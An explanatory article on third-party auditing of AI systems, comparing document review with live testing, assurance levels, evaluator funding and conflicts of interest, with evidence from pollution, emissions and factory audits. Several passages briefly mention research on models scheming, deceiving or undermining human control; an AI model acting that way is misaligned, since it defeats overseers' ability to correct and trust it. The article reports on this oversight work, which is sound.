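# Third-party audits of AI systems: who pays for them, and whether they review documents or test live systems

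## What is a third-party AI audit, and what counts as live testing?

In a third-party AI audit, an outside organisation checks an AI system, or the company that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises. The audit can cover anything from a single program that ranks job applicants to a whole company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Customers, regulators and investors want such audits because they usually cannot inspect the systems themselves and have reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself.

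New York City has had a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools since 2021. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology surveyed further proposals in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Some call for audits of particular uses of AI. Others call for private bodies to certify models, government approval before release, or outside assessors who work inside AI companies.

Whoever orders an audit must decide how the auditor will gather evidence. In a document review, the auditor relies on policies, records, logs, test reports and interviews that the audited company supplies. In live testing, the auditor runs the deployed system, or the same version of it, and measures what it does. Research on AI auditing is similarly divided. Some researchers give a system inputs and assess its outputs, while others examine whether a company manages quality properly, and the two groups seldom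 engage with each other.

### The parties, and some neighbouring services

Accountants have the most fully developed vocabulary for audits. They treat an audit as one form of assurance, which is an independent professional's conclusion meant to give other people confidence in a claim. The international standard for assurance outside financial accounts is ISAE 3000, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants has issued in a national edition, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). The standard requires every engagement to have at least three parties: the auditee, who is responsible for what is being examined; the auditor; and the readers who will act on the report. The auditee may be one of those readers but ordinarily not the only one.

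ISAE 3000 allows the auditee to hire the auditor and agree the terms. One of its examples is a company that hires an auditor to check a sustainability report the company wrote. The client may ask for particular procedures, but the auditor remains responsible for deciding which ones are needed to support the conclusion. The standard also distinguishes attestation engagements, in which someone else, often the auditee, does the measuring and the auditor checks the result, from direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring.

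When the work has no outside reader, it is usually consulting. A consultant who helps a software company repair its bias checks works for that company's benefit, and the two agree on the scope. Agreed-upon procedures look more like an audit because the professional carries out specified steps and reports the facts, but the report leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.

"Evaluation" is a broader term than "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and reserves "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit may include both, but it must also assess the evidence they produce. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a test yields observations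 under particular conditions, while an audit judges whether those observations are adequate for the conclusion and states the limits of that judgement. An auditor might therefore use a score on a safety benchmark, but the score alone is not an audit.

Certification produces a certificate stating that a product or management system meets a standard. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that frontier developers already obtain ISO security certificates, but find little evidence that outside assurance extends to how these companies govern themselves. Two certifiers can do very different amounts of work before issuing the same certificate.

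### A hiring tool with a blind check

In this invented example, a company sells a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100 and shows employers the applicants in order of score. Company policy forbids age from affecting the scores, so an engineer runs a check before each release. The new version scores 2,000 stored CVs labelled by age group, and it is released only if the average for applicants over 50 is within two points of the average for the rest. Years ago, someone deleted all dates from the stored CVs to protect privacy. In June the company prepares version 5, which gives extra points for recent qualifications. Without dates, the check can't detect the effect of those points. It shows a gap of half a point, and version 5 goes live. Real CVs do have dates, and on those the tool scores applicants over 50 about eight points below equally qualified younger applicants.

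The engineer's check is a control, a procedure by which a company keeps a risk within bounds. Auditors assess a control's design and operation separately. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, sets out both assessments in *AS 2201*, its standard on auditing internal controls. Design effectiveness is whether the control would prevent or detect the error if competent people operated it as prescribed, and operating effectiveness is whether competent people do operate it that way. The age check fails on design, because the engineer followed the instructions and the stored CVs could never have shown the fault. If the CVs had kept their dates but the engineer had skipped the check, the control would have failed on operation instead.

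An auditor who relies on a control in a financial audit also needs evidence that it worked for the entire period of reliance, according to the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, so evidence from a single day is not enough. Even a full year of evidence covers only that year. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor gives no conclusion on whether a process will keep working afterwards.

The auditor can also look for the error directly instead of testing the control, here by checking for skewed scores. Accountants call this a substantive procedure, and it does not replace a test of the control. The PCAOB warns auditors not to infer that a control works just because they found no errors. In April, for example, an auditor would have found no age gap in the hiring tool's scores, because version 4 was live and did not reward recent qualifications, but the check was already unable to detect such a gap.

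### The kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

For tests of controls, the PCAOB ranks four methods by how much evidence they produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and reperformance. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, notes that an observation is limited to the moment when it happens and that people may act differently when someone watches. These limits probably explain why observation ranks below inspection of documents, which can cover a year.

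This ranking omits two kinds of evidence that matter for AI. One is confirmation, a written answer that an outsider sends directly to the auditor. The PCAOB generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, so confirmation should rank above the company's own papers. The other is running the system, which neither the PCAOB nor ISAE 3000 lists as a procedure. The most similar procedure they list is reperformance. Running the system should also rank high because both standards generally treat evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than second-hand evidence. Ranking it first extends the accountants' order to software.

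**Asking staff.** The auditor asks the head of product and the engineer whether age affects the scores. Both sincerely say no, because nobody on staff knows about the eight-point gap. The auditor does learn who runs the check and how often, and a specific question about the stored CVs might reveal the missing dates. The PCAOB does not let auditors rely on inquiry alone to conclude that a control works. In *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission mentions that PCAOB inspectors found some financial auditors had responded to a risk of fraud only by asking questions.

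**Watching the process.** The auditor sits beside the engineer during the check on the next version. The engineer follows every step, and the gap is again tiny. This shows that the engineer can do the check properly. It would not expose a habit of skipping the check, since the engineer is unlikely to skip anything while being watched.

In a document review, the auditor reads that the policy forbids age bias, the release log has every signature, and the June report gives a gap of half a point. An auditor who only checks these against the policy will pass the tool. A more careful one might also read that the stored CVs have no dates and that version 5 rewards recent qualifications. Combining these two facts would reveal, without running the tool, that its design could produce a gap, but not whether the gap exists or how large it is.

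To check facts with an outsider, the auditor writes to the firm that hosts the software, which confirms that version 5 has run since June. Employers who use the tool might report complaints, or the ages of the people they shortlisted if they keep such records. None of this information comes through the company. But a shortlist could include few older people for several reasons, and the employer doesn't see how the tool would have ranked the same person with a later graduation date.

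In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats a procedure that company staff performed first. Here the auditor runs the check on version 5 with the 2,000 stored CVs and gets half a point, as the engineer did. Reperformance is the strongest test on the PCAOB's list, but it misses this fault because the auditor uses the company's test data as well as its procedure. If the CVs had kept their dates and the engineer had made up the June result, reperformance would have caught it, because the auditor's number would not have matched.

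**Running the system.** The auditor writes several hundred pairs of CVs with the same skills and recent jobs, gives one CV in each pair a degree from 1988 and the other a degree from 2018, and submits them through the live tool as a customer would. The older applicants score about eight points lower. This is direct evidence that the version employers are using breaks the policy. The result still depends heavily on what the auditor chooses to vary. If the tool ignores birth dates but reads graduation dates, pairs that differed only in date of birth would have shown no difference in scores.

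The auditor also can't tell from the scores what caused the gap, or whether anyone at the company suspected the cause. With what Owotogbe and colleagues call black-box access, an auditor can only query the system and see its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access adds code, documentation, data and the company's own test results. The auditor of the hiring tool would now want outside-the-box access, because the eight-point gap in the live test contradicts the reported gap of half a point. The PCAOB requires auditors to resolve such conflicts between sources, and trying to resolve this one would lead the auditor to the stored CVs and their missing dates.

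### Reasonable and limited assurance

How much an auditor checks depends partly on the level of assurance the client orders. ISAE 3000 defines two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and concludes that the company's statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and reports only that nothing has come to their attention that suggests a material error.

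The work behind limited and reasonable assurance can differ a great deal. A limited engagement may rest mostly on interviews and comparisons of the company's own figures, with little or no testing of controls. For the hiring tool, the auditor could hold two conversations, read the policy and review a table of quarterly averages from the engineer's checks, then truthfully write that no problem had come to their attention. An auditor who notices a sign of trouble has to investigate further. Limited assurance also ranges from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable assurance, so the auditor has to summarise the work in more detail than for reasonable assurance, and readers learn more from that summary than from the conclusion.

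Reasonable assurance is not certainty either, since auditors test samples and use judgement. Nor does it oblige anyone to run the system. Suppose the company claims that it "checks every release for age bias". An auditor could give reasonable assurance on that sentence after thorough work on the release log and a few reperformed checks, and the sentence would be true while the tool marked down older applicants. The claim "age does not affect scores" would be much harder to support without a test of the tool. For this reason the wording of the claim can matter more than the level of assurance, and ISAE 3000 makes a related point about criteria: those unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other. (Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for frontier developers, the AI Assurance Levels.)

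### Four activities that people call testing

An audit report may mention "testing" when the auditor did any of the following.

| What the auditor does | Age gap the auditor sees | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the company's June test report | 0.5 points | That the test took place and gave this result |
| Recalculates the averages from the company's file of scores | 0.5 points | That the scores are genuine and the stored CVs resemble real ones |
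| Tests a pre-release copy of version 5 with the auditor's own CVs | About 8 points | That the company releases the same version with the same settings |
| Tests the deployed tool with the auditor's own CVs | About 8 points | That the tool treats the auditor like any other customer |

The first two are document review, even if they look technical. Recalculation, as the PCAOB defines it, checks only the mathematical accuracy of information. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of a pipeline of AI agents, makes the same distinction. It labels figures from past reports separately from new measurements, because one can verify the calculation behind a claim without reproducing the experiment.

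It is hard to say whether testing a pre-release copy counts as live testing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) explains that technical audits can take place before deployment or continue after it. Audits that continue after deployment pick up changes that come from new data and new users. If the auditor of the hiring tool had tested version 4 in May, the test would have found no problems, but the result would have been worthless by the end of June. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A test of a copy therefore counts as live testing only if the auditor can establish that the same version went into use, and the result is valid only while that version remains in use.

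The version tested has to cover more than the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system fit together, describes one audit of "systems" for classifying melanoma that measured only the model's performance, with figures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects. Employers who buy the hiring tool get a model along with a search page, default filters and their own settings. If a default filter hides everyone who graduated before 2000, the shortlist will include hardly anyone over 50 even if the model is fair, and an auditor who tests only the model will miss this.

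## Who pays AI auditors, and how are their firms organised?

In most outside audits of algorithms, the audited company chooses the auditor and pays the fee (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*). The main exceptions are government institutes, which are publicly funded, and several evaluators of frontier models, which are funded by donations. Both still need an AI company's permission to study a model before its release.

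### Accountants, certifiers and small audit firms

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are networks of national partnerships. Partners own the firms and share the profits, so their approach to AI is shaped both by what they could earn from new kinds of work and by what they would lose if a lawsuit against the firm succeeded. In June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC told the *Financial Times* that they were preparing AI assurance services (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*). They hoped to repeat the profits they had made from checking companies' environmental and social reports. PwC's UK firm was already testing some clients' tools, for example to see whether a chatbot answered accurately.

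Pragasen Morgan, who leads EY's technology risk work in the UK, said that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. EY could face large liabilities if a product it had vouched for went wrong. Models also change over time and do not always react the same way to the same situation.

Accountants normally agree a fixed fee in advance or bill by the hour. Each additional test reduces the firm's profit under a fixed fee, while under hourly billing the client pays for the test and so has a reason to question whether it is necessary. Testing a live system takes engineers and computing time, so someone must be willing to pay for it.

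The client normally picks the audit firm. The firm writes and signs the conclusion, but the client often decides which outsiders receive the report. These firms also sell tax advice and consulting, including help with AI. Accountants' ethics rules restrict them from giving assurance on their own work, but a firm can still hope that a satisfied audit client will buy advice later.

Security and certification firms get more of their income from repeat visits. Schellman, a US firm, certifies clients against ISO standards. It also sells SOC 2 reports, which give an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls, and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a client's systems. An ISO certificate for a management system normally lasts three years. The certifier does a full audit at the start, a shorter one each year, and another full audit before renewal. Certifiers usually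 charge by the auditor-day, and the number of days depends largely on the client's size. A new client therefore brings in several years of fees, but a client that finds the auditor too strict can switch to a competitor for the next cycle.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, forbids them to advise a client on the system they certify, but does not stop them from selling that client several kinds of check. The certifier owns its audit report but must keep the client's information confidential, so the client's customers may see only the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, a newer standard specifically for certifiers of AI management systems, also sets impartiality requirements.

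Small algorithm-audit companies mostly sell single projects, often to an employer that needs a bias audit of a hiring tool or to the tool's vendor. Some also give advice, including one of the earliest, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

Buyers have few ways to compare these firms. According to Kissin, one provider may sell light advice as assurance, while another checks a product against a single law. UK government research found hundreds of firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, but AI developers provide most of it. Without standard terms, auditors and clients set the fee, the scope and the right to publish in their contracts.

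### Evaluators that refuse payment and evaluators that ask for it

A few specialised organisations test frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the non-profits and government institutes in this field had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

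OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, though some decline it. The compensation can be money, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. OpenAI adds that payment never depends on the results.

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI, has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include The Audacious Project, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office.

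METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

AVERI, the non-profit where Miles Brundage works, took no pay for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's policy rules out cash from frontier companies and their executives, but it accepts credits for using the models of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

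Transluce, another non-profit, has agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests of its models. It published the terms in November 2026 in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither Transluce nor its staff take payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace.

Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, generally charges its clients fair market value. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses work if the fee depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants and investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

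Apollo defends its fees by saying that it wants evaluation to become a larger, established industry, and that such industries pay for the work. METR says independent funding has let it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. An evaluator that charges fees risks losing clients, while one that doesn't has to keep raising money. Barnes has written that fundraising limits METR's hiring, especially as pay at AI companies rises sharply. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and too small to support the field as it grows.

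METR refuses cash from the companies but still receives a substantial subsidy in free tokens, meaning free use of their models. It describes these tokens as "significant" and uses them for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew its tokens, METR's costs would therefore rise even on work unrelated to that company. Barnes has listed free access among the things that give METR conflicting incentives.

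### Who controls the report

A company can have a say over a report it did not pay for. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its evaluations of frontier models. But in a note on independence at the start of its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

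Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to obtain its written approval before publishing. This applies whether the evaluator keeps the rights to its work or OpenAI holds them and licenses them back for research and publication. The contracts also class the evaluator's work as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says its review checks confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause in the excerpts does not limit the review to those grounds.

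Transluce negotiated better terms for its pilot. It has editorial control, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affect its conclusions. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above management will see what the public version omits. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part.

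Frontier companies also largely decide who evaluates them. An evaluator can always test a released model as an ordinary customer, but it needs the company's invitation to get deeper access. METR labels 12 of the 15 reports on its list of model evaluations as partnerships with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three reports, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement.

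### Government institutes

Government institutes charge the audited company nothing and choose their own priorities. The UK's AI Security Institute, the largest for which Brundage and colleagues give figures, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially less.

Publicly funded institutes have no fee to lose, but companies take part in their evaluations voluntarily, and a company embarrassed by an institute might not give it early access to its next model. Governments also publish little about their assessments, although the UK institute shares more than most. Brundage and colleagues see further reasons to prefer private auditors under public oversight: private auditors can pay higher salaries, and spreading the authority to investigate makes politically motivated investigations less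 likely.

Public and private evaluators are not fully separate. The UK institute, a public body that evaluates frontier models, is both a partner of and a donor to METR, a private organisation that also evaluates them.

### Shares, jobs and repeat clients

Some of an auditor's interests do not appear in a contract. Many of the people skilled at evaluating frontier models come from the companies that build them, which pay staff partly in shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually cannot sell these shares for some time. A person can therefore join an evaluator while much of their savings depends on the success of a company they are supposed to assess.

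When evaluators' staff own shares in a company they would evaluate, they either sell the shares or move to other work. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, sold all their OpenAI equity to reduce any conflict with METR's work. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. This is harder for a small team, which may have only one or two people with the right skills.

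A former employee may also have promised not to criticise the company. Barnes signed a release with such a clause when leaving OpenAI, and later understood from legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Someone without that advice might have written more cautiously.

People also move from evaluators to AI companies. An evaluator's employee who hopes to do so has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, which can usually offer much higher pay. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. In November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors, evaluators who work inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

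AI auditors will find it difficult to avoid depending on a few clients when only a few companies build frontier models. Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months as a pilot (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If its staff has not grown much since January, that is 30% to 40% of the organisation. A large accounting firm could lose one AI client with little effect on its income, but the loss would probably have an immediate, noticeable effect on the income of an evaluator of Apollo's size.

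An auditor that sells advice to a client it audits may later have to judge its own recommendations. It also risks losing the consulting fees as well as the audit fee if it displeases the client. Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Evaluators can end up reviewing work they helped shape, even if they don't sell advice. METR developed an early approach in which companies add safeguards as their models become more capable, and it reports that many developers have adopted policies built on the idea. When METR assesses such a company, it may be looking at safeguards based on its own proposal. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. In the new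 pilot, Apollo will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine human control. The earlier research gives Apollo knowledge a newcomer would lack, but also a stake in methods it helped develop.

Apollo also offers a product called Watcher. Apollo's published conflict-of-interest rules cover grants, investments and fees that depend on results, but do not mention selling products to a company under evaluation.

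### Prices

OpenAI's contracts help explain why evaluators' fees are hard to find. The excerpts from OpenAI list the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator could not publish its fee without permission. OpenAI names the forms of payment but no amounts, and Apollo gives no figure for "fair market value". The companies pay no cash for METR's evaluations or the Transluce pilot, but they provide computing and access.

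Financial audit fees give a sense of what AI audits might cost in a mature market. Koivula and Tlaie put the average audit fees of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Two AI companies paying $50 million each would together spend more than the UK institute's annual budget.

### Grading independence by who pays

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose four grades instead, according to who controls the auditor.

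| Grade | Who audits, and who pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company engages and pays |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access |

The Big Four, certifiers and most small audit firms belong in grade 2, as does Apollo when it charges a client. To illustrate what the grades might mean in practice, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume in a model that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, a firm paid by the audited company 90%, and an auditor appointed by a third party all of them. They did not measure these figures.

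Under this scheme, an audit is graded on payment, on whether the auditor relies on the same AI components as the system under audit, and on whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who used the company's model to check the company's own account of events would get 0.

The scale has no obvious place for evaluators funded by donations. METR takes no fee from the companies, which makes it more independent than grade 2 requires, but no third party appoints it or can force a company to give it access. The UK institute is similarly hard to place, because the public pays for its evaluations but a company can still refuse to take part.

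## Does it change the findings when the audited company pays?

Auditors often report fewer problems when the audited company hires and pays them. Most of the evidence comes from industries other than AI, and the size of the effect varies widely. The size seems to depend largely on how easily the company can switch auditors and how likely a missed problem is to be discovered.

### One more test

Suppose an auditor working for a fixed fee is deciding whether to run one more test of a client's AI system. The test costs the auditor *c* and finds a serious fault with probability *p*. If the auditor reports a fault, the client leaves with probability *q*, and the auditor loses future business worth *V*. If the auditor skips the test, any fault the test would have found stays in the system and is later discovered with probability *r*, which costs the auditor *L* in damages and lost reputation.

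On average, skipping the test costs the auditor p × r × L, and running it costs c + p × q × V. The test pays only if:

p × r × L > c + p × q × V

The first row of this table uses invented numbers: p = 0.05, r = 0.1, L = $5 million, q = 0.3, V = $2 million and c = $20,000. Each of the other rows changes one of them.

| Situation | Average cost of skipping the test | Average cost of running it | Does the auditor run it? |
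|---|---|---|---|
| The client can dismiss the auditor | $25,000 | $50,000 | No |
| The client cannot dismiss the auditor (q = 0) | $25,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Someone else covers the cost of the test (c = 0) | $25,000 | $30,000 | No |
| Missed faults come to light more often (r = 0.25) | $62,500 | $50,000 | Yes |

In the first row, $30,000 of the $50,000 comes from the risk of losing the client. The test would be worth running only if that risk fell from 30% to below 5%. Even a free test wouldn't be worth running, because a fault costs the auditor an average of $600,000 in lost business if reported and $500,000 if missed.

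Protecting the auditor from dismissal (q = 0) makes live testing worthwhile for the auditor, but only by $5,000. The auditor would still skip a test that cost $26,000, so a fixed fee can discourage live tests even when the client has no power over the auditor.

An auditor who skips the test doesn't have to lie. The report can truthfully say that the auditor found no serious faults.

The model leaves out a good deal. Most auditors want to do the job properly, and some clients are grateful to hear about a fault while they can still fix it quietly. Clients may also choose auditors by reputation, with those who need a credible report preferring strict auditors and those with something to hide preferring lenient ones. An auditor worried about liability can narrow the wording of the conclusion instead of testing more. The model also treats an audit firm as one person who calculates deliberately,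 but real firms consist of many people who may not notice what influences them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the regulator. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for submitting an inaccurate report.

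Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. About half continued to hire their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest, and the plants had to accept them. A central fund paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.

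In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineering colleges also ran back-checks at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The researchers did not warn those auditors or use the results to set their pay, so these back-checks show how accurate ordinary audits were. The table covers eight air and water pollutants.

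| Share of readings above the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| According to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Auditors hired by the plants thus reported only about a third of the violations. That is much worse than the 90% Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed for a client-paid firm in their illustrative model. However, their figure covers only faults the auditor has found, and some of Gujarat's auditors probably did not look for violations.

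The false readings also clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, the auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. Honest measurement errors would not produce this pattern. The reform reduced the share of plants that auditors put in this range to 39%, but the back-checks found 14%, so some false reporting continued.

The same audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed. Of the 34 firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that readings from plants in the reformed system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Because the comparison is within firms, this difference can't be explained by the reform attracting more honest ones.

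Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

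The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cleanup happened mainly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

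The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. In the model's terms, random assignment reduced the risk that an honest auditor would lose the client (q), and the higher flat fee covered the cost of measuring (c). Back-checks made a false report more likely to be detected (r), and the bonus meant that inaccurate auditors earned less.

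The parts probably also depend on each other. If a central fund paid auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep shopping for lenient ones. If auditors were paid more without back-checks, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it to the plant. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the measurements.

Two results give some indication of what individual parts of the reform did, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants outside the reform if they had recently had a back-check there, presumably because they realised it could happen again. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that auditors can report very inaccurately when clients choose and pay them.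 It is also strong evidence that a package of reforms can correct most of the inaccuracy, but it doesn't show that moving the fee to a central fund would be enough.

India has since adopted one part of the package nationally. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued Environment Audit Rules that call for assigning auditors to projects at random. But the rules also list, among an auditor's tasks, audits assigned by a project's owner, and they leave audit fees to later guidelines. It is therefore unclear how much choice the audited company will lose.

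### Garages that compete for drivers

In New York State, drivers choose and pay a private garage to test their car's emissions. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 testing stations from 2007 to 2010 to see whether stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Nearly all the stations depended on paying customers, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of who pays, and mainly shows the effect of customers being able to switch stations more easily.

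New York State fixes the price of a car test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can compete on leniency but not on price. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. A station that lost a driver could also lose service and repair work, which cost an estimated $2,200 a year for one common model, far more than the test.

Each additional competing station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, the increase is larger relative to the number of cars that should have failed. Bennett and colleagues calculate that one more competitor led to a pass for about one in every 100 of those cars. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and new stations responded to competition much more strongly than established ones.

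Busy areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as having better mechanics, so the researchers looked at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the police or a utility. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition raised pass rates for cars from before 2001 but had almost no effect on newer cars, whose results were harder to manipulate. Mechanics can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but the car then needs driving before its self-checks are complete. The rules let the older cars take the test with two incomplete self-checks and the newer ones with only one.

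This evidence is indirect, since Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates. They found the pattern in a state with active enforcement. In 2010, New York officials made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, including at least one at every station, and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

### Factory audits with different payers

Large brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Sometimes the brand pays, and sometimes the factory or an agent does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses this variation to study payment more directly, with records of 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

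When the factory or an agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The analysis compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, cannot explain the result. Brands rather than factories nearly always decided who would pay, and interviewees told the researchers that this decision did not depend on a factory's record of violations. But the choice was not random, and brands may have had reasons that the data do not show.

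Other factors affected the findings about as much as who paid. Auditors reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. All-female teams reported about 6% more than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine in-house courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. If a buyer took over the fee but kept sending the same poorly trained auditors, their lack of training could easily offset any increase in reported violations.

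Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this study had no back-checks, so a higher count might mean that auditors found more real violations or that they were more willing to record trivial ones. The effect of payment may also be smaller than in Gujarat because factories had less power over the auditors. The brand usually ordered the audit and read the report, so a factory that paid for it probably couldn't choose a more lenient firm.

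### Bias that auditors do not notice

Fabricated pollution readings suggest deliberate dishonesty, but a conflict of interest can also bias people who are trying to be fair. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that this unintentional bias is more common among financial auditors than deliberate dishonesty. They describe a process of "moral seduction", in which pressure to favour the client builds gradually and most auditors never realise how much it has affected their judgement.

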